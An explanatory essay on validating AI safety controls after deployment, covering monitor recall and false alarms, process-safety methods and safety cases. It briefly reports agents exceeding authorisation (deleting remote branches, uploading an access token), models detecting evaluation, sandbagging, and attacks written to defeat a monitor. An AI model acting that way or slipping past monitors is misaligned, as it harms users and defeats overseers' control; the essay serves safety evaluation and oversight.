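# Measuring AI Safety Properties After Deployment and Validating Safety Controls

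## Safety claims, safety controls and validation

Companies that build and run AI systems make claims about how those systems behave. They may claim that a chatbot refuses to help anyone build a weapon, that a coding agent (a model that runs commands and edits files for a user) stays within its permissions, or that a monitor watches the agent and stops it when it oversteps. Most of the evidence for such claims comes from tests before release. Measurement after deployment tests whether the claims still hold in live use, meaning operation with real users, data or tools, including use inside the developer's own company. Validation means showing with evidence that a safeguard does what people rely on it to do, in the conditions where they rely on it.

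Tests before release don't fully show how a model will behave after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers run most of these tests in controlled environments, that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Participants in the workshops behind the report agreed far more on the need for monitoring than on how to do it. One complained that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how", a problem that is partly one of vocabulary.

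### Properties, claims and controls

A safety property is something that must be true of a system for it to be safe, such as never acting outside its permissions. A safety claim states that a system has such a property under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an international standard's definition of safety, which says that a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Nobody can check a claim that omits those conditions. A safety control is an action, device or procedure that people rely on to prevent a specified harm or limit its effects. A system can have a safety property without a control that enforces it, as when an agent never tries to delete a production database.

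Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests. The safety property is that it gives no usable help with, for example, making a pathogen more dangerous. The developer's claim might be that the model refuses such requests through its public interface in every supported language. The control is the training that produces the refusals, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) classify in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* as a control that developers set in advance. If someone later alters the model so that it stops refusing, Manheim and Homewood count this as the failure or circumvention of a control, not as the absence of one.

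A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent works. If it blocks network access, the block is the safety control, and the safety property is that nothing in the session can send data out. No one has to judge whether a particular upload is dangerous, because no upload can happen. However, the block also makes the agent less useful. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but laborious: each new capability needs its own configuration, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

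The post is mainly about a monitor. Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask a user to approve each action. Operations that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go through without a check. Everything else goes to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the decision. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower pass with written reasoning. The safety property is that the agent takes no dangerous action that the user has not authorised. Anthropic's internal incident log records such actions. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

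Manheim and Homewood would divide monitors into two groups. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as a monitor that blocks a command before it runs. They use "oversight" when people detect and remedy failures afterwards, which would include a monitor that goes through yesterday's logs. The wider definition of a safety control covers both, because an operator can rely on either one to prevent harm or cut it short. Manheim and Homewood warn that oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, and that even human reviewers of past events often miss them. This warning applies to both kinds of monitor.

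### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what the customer needs where the customer will use it. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" NASA runs validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions to judge how well the product will serve typical users. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, takes the same distinction from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management.

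Engineers can verify the sandbox fairly easily by attempting the connections that the specification forbids and confirming that each one fails. Validating it is harder, because the operator may be relying on it to protect a customer's records, and an agent with no network access can still delete the copy it is working on. For the refusing model, a test team can verify that it refuses every prompt on a list of 5,000, but the operator needs to know whether it also refuses people who are determined to get dangerous help and will phrase their requests in ways the list does not contain. Verifying the monitor would establish that it runs on every command, returns a verdict before the command executes and blocks the command when the verdict is yes, but a monitor that passes these checks can still let through half of the actions it is meant to stop.

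Validation also requires knowledge that may be split between parties. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model but rarely knows how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the purpose but lacks the technical insight. In the same outline, NIST warns that evaluation results become outdated as the environment changes, and that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria. For such requirements, NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, in *Measure*, part of the guidance that accompanies its AI risk framework. This is useful, but documenting a gap gives an operator no grounds for relying on the control. The vocabulary is also unsettled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, still invited comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

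### Harm that happened and controls that responded

In live use, an operator can track outcome measures, which count harms such as deleted databases or leaked files, and performance measures, which count how often the control responded when it should have. A month without harm may mean that the monitor caught everything or that the agents attempted nothing dangerous, so it doesn't by itself show that the control works.

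Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one measure of each kind. To measure performance, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The main strength of this design is that it provides ground truth, meaning a correct answer about whether each case was a failure that does not depend on the control under test. The experimenters knew which commands were dangerous because they had planted them. However, the commands were clear-cut cases, and the testers were not working on projects of their own that a bad command could ruin.

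To measure outcomes, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This measure is closer to what an operator cares about, but it is weaker evidence in other respects. It excludes sessions that the pipeline never flagged, and because auto mode was still optional, the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

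### Whether a number measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where testers can't observe a trait like personality directly and need grounds for believing that a questionnaire captures it. The study used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as "harmlessness" in alignment. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

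One way to test for this problem is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should put models in roughly the same order, and should agree more with each other than with benchmarks that measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a score from a well-known test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias figure that developers report with a new commercial model. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since two benchmarks may define "bias" in different and equally defensible ways. However, a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which definition the benchmark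 uses.

Monitors in live use have the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide what counts as an unauthorised action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Careful reviewers could disagree about such a case, and how they resolve it affects the miss rate. Anthropic drew its real examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the resulting miss rate describes failures that somebody noticed.

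### Recall, false alarms and rare failures

Two rates describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of real failures it catches; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. The quick first pass in Anthropic's monitor flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a recall of 83%.

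The final false-alarm rate rests on more evidence than the final miss rate, since it comes from 10,000 real actions and the miss rate comes from only 52. The monitor missed about nine of those 52, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on which failures are tested. The same monitor caught about 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In later work with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to defeat the monitor. A strengthened version missed 7%, but Anthropic cautioned against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic.

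The usefulness of a monitor's alarms also depends on the base rate, which is how common failures are. Suppose a service runs 10 million agent sessions a month, and one in 100,000 contains a serious unauthorised action, for a total of 100 such sessions. Its monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised action | 90 | 10 | 100 |
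| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one in 112 flags (0.9%) is correct. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p*, the share of flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, most flags are false alarms. Perfect recall would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. Reviewing all 10,090 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours a month, or five people working full time.

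Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless here. This monitor's accuracy is 99.9%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.999% and catch nobody. Accuracy therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of protection.

The unit of exposure also needs to be chosen carefully, because exposure, the number of opportunities for a failure, is the denominator of every failure rate. The example counts sessions, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action. If every harmless session had 100 actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of those sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

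Now put the operator in front of the screen. The operator sees about 10,090 flags and, after review, 90 real cases. The other ten lie among nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, at a rate of about one in a million. One or two may surface on their own, through a customer's complaint or a missing database, but a quiet leak of data may never come to light. Recall is 90 divided by the total number of real failures, and the operator does not have that total. Several quite different months would look the same:

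| Serious failures in the month | Recall | Total flags | Real cases after review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10,090 | 90 | 10 |
| 200 | 45% | 10,090 | 90 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10,089 | 90 | 910 |

Telling these rows apart requires a further measurement, such as a close review of sessions the monitor did not flag, because reviewing the flags more carefully cannot distinguish them.

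The operator has to decide whether it can rely on the monitor, and on what evidence. Customers want agents that work through the night without anyone approving each step, and the operator cites the monitor as its reason for thinking this is safe. An auditor would ask about operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked in practice over a period. The operator could produce 90 catches but no recall figure.

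## The view that a measure must be measurable in use to count as a control

Safety engineers in mines and chemical plants would say this operator's monitor does not yet count as a control. They might well let it keep running, but they would not accept it as a reason to remove another protection, such as a person who approves each step, until someone could show how often the monitor works.

### Mines, chemical plants and audits

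The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry association, saw a pattern of major accidents in which companies had known about the risks but had not always put their controls into effect. Its *Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) therefore gives safety staff three criteria that a measure must meet to count as a control. It must be a human act, an object or a system, it must prevent or mitigate an unwanted event, and its performance must be "specified, observable, measurable and auditable."

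ICMM does not count management plans, procedures, rules, training, supervision or maintenance as controls, though they may support one and make up much of a typical safety manual. Jim Joy, a specialist in mining risk, states the requirement more bluntly in *A Mining Guest Blog Series by Jim Joy* (2022), writing that if nobody can effectively measure a control's status against a defined specification, "it cannot be a control, and especially not a critical control". A critical control is one whose failure would significantly raise the risk even with the other controls in place. ICMM has since kept its position. The 2026 edition of its guide has stronger criteria for verifying critical controls, according to Nkomfe (2026), in *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety*.

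ICMM's worked example is the enclosed cab that protects the driver of a mining vehicle from diesel particulates. The specification requires air pressure high enough to keep particulates out, an alarm for when the pressure drops, and an intake filter that is more than 99% efficient. Mechanics inspect the filter every 500 hours and replace it every 1,000. If 5% of inspections find a ventilation problem that nobody fixes before the truck returns to service, managers must shut down, review or investigate. These checks are required even when there have been no accidents, because one control can fail unnoticed while another prevents the accident.

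Staff in this scheme measure the cab's condition, not the illnesses it prevents, and infer that it protects the driver. That inference is reasonable because air flows out of a pressurised cab and keeps particulates from coming in. A monitor on an AI agent has no such physical link between condition and protection. Its operator can specify, measure and audit that it ran on every session, answered within a second and never went offline, but a monitor with 9% recall could meet all of those standards. Joy asks for a way to identify a control's effectiveness and, in the next sentence, for a way to measure its status. The two are nearly the same for a truck cab but not for a monitor, so ICMM's question is only worth asking about a monitor if "performance" means catching failures.

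Chemical engineers quantify how well safeguards perform. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) described their method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). Before this method, according to CCPS, people sometimes decided how much protection a plant needed based on subjective arguments, emotional appeals or who was loudest. Some plants had also accumulated "safety critical" equipment just to be safe, and at least one company shortened its list significantly after applying the method.

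An analyst estimates how many times a year some trigger occurs, such as a pump failure. The analyst then multiplies this by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand (the probability that it fails when needed) and compares the result with a tolerable frequency. The analyst counts only independent protection layers in this calculation. According to AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, such a layer must be "capable of preventing a scenario from proceeding to the undesired consequence", regardless of what the trigger or the other layers do. It must also have seven attributes, one of which is "Validated, Maintained and Audited".

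William Bridges, a primary author of the CCPS book, later set out validation requirements with Casarez in *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020). They accept a layer only if it cuts the frequency at least tenfold, which means a probability of failure of 0.1 or less, and only if the site has data to support the figure. When the layer is a worker's response to an alarm, the data come from drills. Workers must respond correctly and in time in 90% of recorded drills to justify a figure of 0.1, and in 99% to justify 0.01. A site needs 29 drills in a row without a failure to show a 90% success rate with 95% confidence, and 299 to show 99% with the same confidence.

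One of their worksheets concerns a drum that would rupture, probably killing someone, if hot liquid flowed back into it from a reactor. The pumps that normally prevent this shut down about once in ten years. A shut-off valve fails one time in ten and a set of relief valves one time in a thousand, so the expected frequency of a rupture is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 per year, or once in 100,000 years, which is ten times better than the target. The pipe also contains two one-way check valves that nobody inspects or tests. They stay in the pipe, and the worksheet lists them as safeguards with no number beside them.

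Financial auditors instead test a control's design and its operating effectiveness separately. Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above $10,000. To test the design, an auditor asks whether the rule would stop a fraudulent payment if staff followed it. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor samples such payments from the whole period and checks that two authorised people signed each one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, requires both tests for the controls that auditors rely on in judging a company's financial reporting. The same division appears in technology firms' SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a service provider's security and related controls. A Type I report covers design on a given date, while a Type II report also covers operation over a period, usually of several months.

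An AI company that gives its customers a list of safeguards and some pre-release test results is providing roughly the evidence behind a Type I report. A Type II report would add useful proof that the safeguards ran. But just as two signatures on an invoice don't prove that either person read it, proof that the safeguards ran could still leave their recall unknown.

Practice in these industries falls short of the rules. According to the conference paper *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, auditability is the criterion analysts tend to leave until last, and often nobody considers it until someone has to do the audit, if one happens at all. Joy mentions a mining company in which 80% of the critical controls were human acts, and he concedes that acts are hard to verify by observation.

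### Proof testing

A plant may go years without needing a relief valve, so its operator can't estimate the valve's reliability by counting successes. The valve can also seize up without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore run proof tests. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that they can be repaired.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ a year, and a technician tests the device every *T* years and repairs any fault on the spot. Just after a test, the device works. At a time *t* after the test, the probability that it has silently failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. A demand may come at any moment between two tests, so the analyst needs the average of λ*t* over the interval:

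average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, or one hidden fault per 50 years of service, yearly tests give the valve an average probability of failing when needed of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.02 / 24, or about 0.0008, which is one-twelfth as high, though only how often the valve is tested has changed. With no tests, the probability rises every year, and no one knows by how much. This is the best argument for the view, because it makes measurement part of the protection.

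The formula assumes that every test finds every hidden fault, that faults arise at a constant rate, and that demands arrive independently of whether the device is working. If tests miss some kinds of fault, testing more often helps much less. Suppose they find 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until the operator replaces the device after ten years. The missed faults alone contribute 0.002 × 10 / 2 = 0.01. Monthly tests then bring the total to about 0.011, against 0.019 for yearly tests, so testing twelve times as often cuts the risk by less than half. Human error also limits how far the risk can fall. Bridges and Casarez estimate a probability of between 0.01 and 0.04 that someone has left a relief valve's isolation valve closed, which is far higher than the 0.0008.

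Software controls can develop faults when people change them. Suppose an operator updates its sandbox configuration every week, and one update in 200 opens a forbidden network route without anyone noticing. That produces an average of 0.26 hidden faults a year. If the operator tests the block once a year, the average probability that the route is open is about 0.12. Daily testing reduces it to about 0.0004, and testing each update before it goes live could catch the fault before any agent runs. SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, recommends testing before each update, and gives the example of a document-search system that has gained three repositories and two external connections in the six months since its only test. However, these averages understate the risk from an agent that looks for openings, because it is most likely to try the route when the route is open.

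A model that screens outputs has a different kind of fault. If it fails to recognise some category of dangerous answer, it has done so since its release, and it will pass monthly tests for years if the test set omits that category. Its probability of failure on demand is then the share of real demands that fall in the category, which does not depend on *T*. Frequent testing can reveal an outage or a bad update, but a blind spot will show up only with new test cases, whether the tester runs them offline or plants them in the live stream as seeded tests.

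### Five AI safeguards

An agent asked to wipe a customer database may decline, or it may try and fail because its credentials do not permit deletion. The database stays intact in both cases. SC Media warns that many security tests do not distinguish these cases, because they record how the model responds and never check what the system would have allowed. It recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the forbidden request and confirming that the system still blocks the action. A tester could do this with a script that issues the deletion command. The result does not depend on how the model was trained, how it happens to respond or how the request is worded, and the tester does not need to know how often real agents attempt deletions.

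A companion article in SC Media describes a documentation agent that passed a vulnerability scan but still returned classified files to people without clearance. Nobody had checked whether the search system enforced each user's permissions before it passed files to the model. Such a check is useful only to the extent that the permissions are correct, so they need separate testing.

The table applies ICMM's question and the tenfold rule to five common measures. The performance standards are illustrations.

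| Measure | A standard that someone could test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rule | No connection leaves the session, whatever runs inside it | Passes |
| Output filter | Blocks at least 90% of harmful answers | Passes on known cases; disputed in live use |
| Human approval | Reviewers reject at least 90% of planted dangerous requests | Measurable, but has done badly when measured |
| Written instruction to the model | None for the instruction itself, only for the model's compliance | Fails for ICMM; Manheim and Homewood count it as a control |
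| Alignment training | None for the training itself, only for the resulting behaviour | Disputed |

The sandbox qualifies as a control only for a stated harm. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may qualify as an independent layer in one scenario and not in another. A network block, for instance, counts only against data theft. The operator must also account for everything that could disable the block. Bridges and Casarez include all of a protective layer's connections and bypasses within its boundary, so if a user can switch the sandbox off with one setting, the operator must include that setting in the calculation.

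An output filter is a model or classifier that checks an answer before the user sees it. Its operator can specify what it should block and test it on labelled examples. Someone who holds the view strictly would say that this validates the filter only for those examples and leaves its performance on real traffic unknown. A more lenient reader would accept the test as a specification that the filter meets, just as a valve's certificate counts towards its qualification. However, the valve's maker can use physics to predict performance in the plant from the bench test, while the filter's maker has to show that the examples resemble real traffic.

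Human approval can meet ICMM's definition of a control, because a human act can be a control and drills make it measurable. It can still get no credit. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the testers' probability of failure was about 0.86, well above the limit of 0.1. The monitor that replaced them was slightly above the limit, at 0.11. On a scale in ICMM's guide, even the best controls that depend on individual skill are inadequate for the most severe events. Manheim and Homewood are similarly wary of having a person sign off on a decision that a computer has in effect already made, which they call "a veneer of human oversight".

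These results do not show that every kind of approval fails. Coding tools ask for permission many times a day, mostly for harmless steps, and two engineers who review one production change a week might do far better. In one of Bridges and Casarez's examples, an operator's response to a low tank level is only a possible protective layer. To make it a valid one, they recommend describing the response in a troubleshooting guide and having each operator practise it once a year. A company could have its approvers practise in the same way.

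ICMM says plainly that rules are not controls, and the instruction "never delete production data", placed in the text that a model receives before each task, is a rule. Manheim and Homewood, however, count such instructions as controls, along with the training that produces refusals. These instructions differ from a rule in a mine's handbook, which has no effect on a miner who has not read it, because a model processes its instruction every time. A tester can also compare the model's behaviour with and without the text. But this comparison measures the model's compliance, and the instruction itself cannot stop a model that does not follow it.

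The dispute over alignment training is harder to settle. ICMM excludes training, but it means the training of workers. Alignment training changes the machine itself, so hardening steel may be a closer comparison, and engineers do rely on hardened steel. But engineers can cut up a sample of the steel to test it, and nobody has an equivalent test that shows how a model will act on every input.

In process safety, Bridges and Casarez don't count an operator's response as a protective layer when the same operator's error started the trouble. By that rule, a model's good character doesn't count as protection in a scenario that begins with the model deciding to do something harmful, though it might in one that begins with a malicious user. Bridges and Casarez also let a site claim a low frequency for a triggering event if it can prove the frequency. Alignment training might similarly be credited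 with making dangerous attempts rare, but to prove that they are rare, the developer would have to count them in live use, including the ones its monitors miss.

### Risks that nobody can measure

Some developers apply measurability to risks as well as to controls. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that for it to track a dangerous capability, the risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these conditions in the April 2025 version. If a covered system reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before deployment that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

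OpenAI put five areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the conditions into a second group, called Research Categories. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and evaluations for these areas, but it did not announce a matching requirement to have safeguards in place before deployment. It removed persuasion from the framework, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The announcement does not specify which condition each area failed, so some may lack a plausible route to harm rather than a way to measure them.

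Requiring measurability has opposite effects for controls and for risks. A control that nobody can measure does not count, so the company has to assume that the danger is greater and add protection. But when the risk itself is hard to measure, the company may have fewer obligations than it would if the risk were better understood. Sandbagging is an awkward case because a model that hides its abilities during tests makes other risks harder to measure too. OpenAI has a fair reason for requiring that risks be measurable, since a threshold that no one can detect a model crossing would commit the company to nothing definite. ICMM, however, recommends that mining companies choose which events to prevent by their maximum foreseeable consequences, because people judge the likelihood of rare disasters poorly, and it asks for measurement only when companies choose the controls.

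### Keeping a measure without giving it credit

An obvious objection is that a safeguard can work whether or not anyone measures it. Suppose the two uninspected check valves would stop nine backflows out of ten. The drum would then rupture once in a million years, and the official calculation would overstate the danger tenfold. The overstatement does no harm at a plant that already meets its target, but elsewhere it could lead a company to buy equipment it doesn't need or give up a useful process. Similarly, *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* says that when layers share a component, ignoring one of them "may be too pessimistic", while treating them as independent may be too optimistic.

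Process engineers reply that the check valves can stay and may benefit the plant, but they assume in their calculations that the valves do nothing. An AI company would likewise keep the alignment training, the written instructions and the unvalidated filter, but decide what the agent may do as if none of them existed. If the agent would be too dangerous without them, the company should restrict the agent's access or add a control that it can test.

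This is a good reply, but it has drawbacks. Bridges and Casarez allow a site to run an uncredited safeguard until it breaks, unless a credited layer depends on it. An uncredited filter may likewise have no owner or maintenance budget, and a model update could disable it without anyone noticing. The rule may also lead developers to fund whatever is easiest to test. A developer could earn credit for a sandbox rule that prevents a minor harm but none for training that prevents a major one.

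The tenfold minimum also exists partly for convenience. CCPS calls its method semiquantitative and simplified. If a company had good evidence that its filter stops at least half of harmful answers, a more detailed calculation could reasonably halve the estimate of expected harm, while the simplified method would give the filter no credit. Some decisions need only a comparison. Anthropic's approvers and its monitor would both have failed the 0.1 limit, but comparing them still gave a reason to prefer the monitor for commands of that kind.

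The view is hardest to accept where no testable control exists. No sandbox can stop a chatbot from explaining something dangerous in its answer, and the operator cannot have a person read millions of replies before they go out. Manheim and Homewood note that controls set in advance may be "the only viable strategy" when a system is too fast or human review too expensive. A mining company in that position would be expected to stop work. One respondent in the surveys that Joy cites said that if a critical control doesn't exist, "the business cannot operate". An AI developer that wants to operate anyway needs some other basis for counting the model's training as protection, such as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

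## The view that a structured argument can justify reliance without live measurement

A nuclear plant's operator can't wait for accidents to find out how well the plant prevents them, so it writes a safety case instead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of design and revise it until the system goes out of service.

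People who want safety cases for AI also start from the difficulty of measuring rare failures. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in 10 billion sessions. A service with 10 million sessions a month would see this about once in 83 years, so its operator would learn almost nothing about the risk from several months without a catastrophe. The operator must still decide this year whether to run the service. On this view, the operator has to base that decision on an argument that combines the system's design, an analysis of what could go wrong, test results and any operating records.

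The process engineers would keep an unmeasured safeguard but give it no credit in their risk calculations. Holders of this view reply that a chatbot's developer relies on alignment training every day, whether or not it counts that training in its calculations, and that writing down the argument for doing so at least lets other people challenge it.

Buhl and colleagues applied the method to the most capable AI models in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed that developers of such models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on someone else's model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute began publishing sketches and templates.

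Some of this early work used inability arguments, in which the developer shows that a model could not cause the harm even if it tried, so the case doesn't depend on any safeguard working. These arguments stop holding as models become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer whose model might be that capable has to base its case on its safeguards instead.

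### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of component that many AI safety cases have. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

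Suppose an operator claims that its monitor catches at least 90% of serious unauthorised actions in live use. Its evidence is that the monitor caught 285 of 300 test cases, or 95%, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 97%. To support the claim, the operator must also argue that the test cases resemble what agents do in live use. Without that argument, the evidence covers only the 300 test cases. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that omitted this kind of argument and rested the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence.

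Lee and colleagues distinguish several types of argument. In a comparative argument, the developer claims that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. This is tempting for AI because there is often no correct answer to check the system's output against. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the earlier arrangement. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the human testers blocked so few dangerous commands that a monitor could easily do better and still miss most of the commands it should stop.

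A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. The philosopher John Pollock used the term for considerations that remove someone's justification for a belief, and safety engineers now distinguish three forms. One is a rebutting defeater, which contradicts the claim, as when investigators find that the monitor missed half of last month's dangerous actions. Another is an undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the monitor's underlying model may have labelled the 300 test cases, so that the monitor was graded against its own model's judgments.

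An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is accurate. Suppose all 300 cases are sound but come from sessions of under an hour, while customers now leave agents running all night. The monitor may still catch 90% of dangerous actions, but the tests are no longer good evidence that it does. Arguments about AI systems are especially prone to this problem. Lee and colleagues note that a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when the model changes, so the configuration it tested can disappear without notice. They add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, so a complete hazard list can be out of date two months later.

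### A safety case for the monitor

The operator with 10 million sessions a month wants to let agents work overnight without human approval. Its top-level claim might be that, with the current model, tools and permissions, no more than 20 serious unauthorised actions a month get past the monitor. The limit of 20 is illustrative, and a real operator would have to defend it separately. Five subclaims support the top-level claim.

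| Subclaim | Main support | Live indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Every risky command waits for a verdict, and a blocked command never runs | Design and live records | Any risky command in the execution log without an earlier approval |
| Agents attempt at most 200 serious unauthorised actions a month | Live records and tests of the model | More than 200 confirmed catches |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of the kinds of action in its test set | Tests | None |
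| Live attempts resemble the test set | Reasoning | A confirmed failure that fits no test category |
| Agents do not favour actions that the monitor tends to miss | Reasoning, with some help from tests | None |

If there are at most 200 attempts and the monitor misses at most 10% of them, at most about 20 get past it. The last two subclaims are meant to justify applying the miss rate from the test set to live attempts.

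The indicators differ greatly in strength. A log entry showing that an unapproved command ran would refute the first subclaim, and a long log without such an entry is good evidence for it, provided that the log comes from the machine that executes commands and not from the monitor. The indicator for the limit of 200 attempts is much weaker. More than 200 confirmed catches would refute the subclaim, but a lower count would not establish it, because the monitor may have missed other attempts. The operator's 90 confirmed catches are well below the limit, but they are as consistent with 910 misses that month, for a total of 1,000 attempts, as with 10.

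The operator can rule out the worse month only by relying on the recall tests and the argument that live attempts resemble the test set. The operator's sales material would list 90 catches and 95% recall in testing, while the safety case lets readers see that the whole claim depends on a resemblance nobody has measured. Making that dependence visible is much of the practical value of writing a safety case, even when the argument turns out to be weak.

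### Safety performance indicators

The demand that a control be measurable has influenced safety cases too. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for companies to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety cases. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's principal author, describes such an indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to fix the argument or the vehicle.

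An ordinary performance figure, such as a monitor's average response time, can worsen without falsifying anything in the safety case. But if a carmaker claims that its vehicles come too close to pedestrians no more than once in a given number of miles, it can test that claim by counting every such approach. Nobody gets hurt in the great majority of them, so the carmaker may learn that the claim is false before there is a collision.

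A dynamic safety case is revised routinely as the system or the evidence about it changes. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that keeps the argument in a form a computer can check, connects it to safety performance indicators and marks the affected claims for revision when an indicator crosses its threshold. Lee and colleagues build on that proposal with two tools and a registry. One tool would assemble the case from risk assessments and test results and update it with each design change. The other would help regulators or accredited third parties check it. The registry would keep the approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed.

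The monitor's top-level claim could have its own indicator, based on customers' reports of damage that the monitor failed to stop. Suppose customers notice and report one miss in ten. At the limit of 20 misses a month, the operator would expect two reports. If reports arrive independently, it would receive six or more in fewer than 2% of months, so six is a reasonable threshold. If recall fell to 45% and 110 actions got past the monitor in a month, the operator would expect 11 reports and have about a 96% chance of receiving at least six.

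That is a useful test of a claim about failures the monitor missed, and it needs no reviewers. But it depends heavily on how often customers notice those failures. If they report only one miss in a hundred, as they might with hard-to-spot data leaks, the same 110 misses produce about one report a month, the chance of six or more falls to about 0.1%, and the dashboard indicator would still show green.

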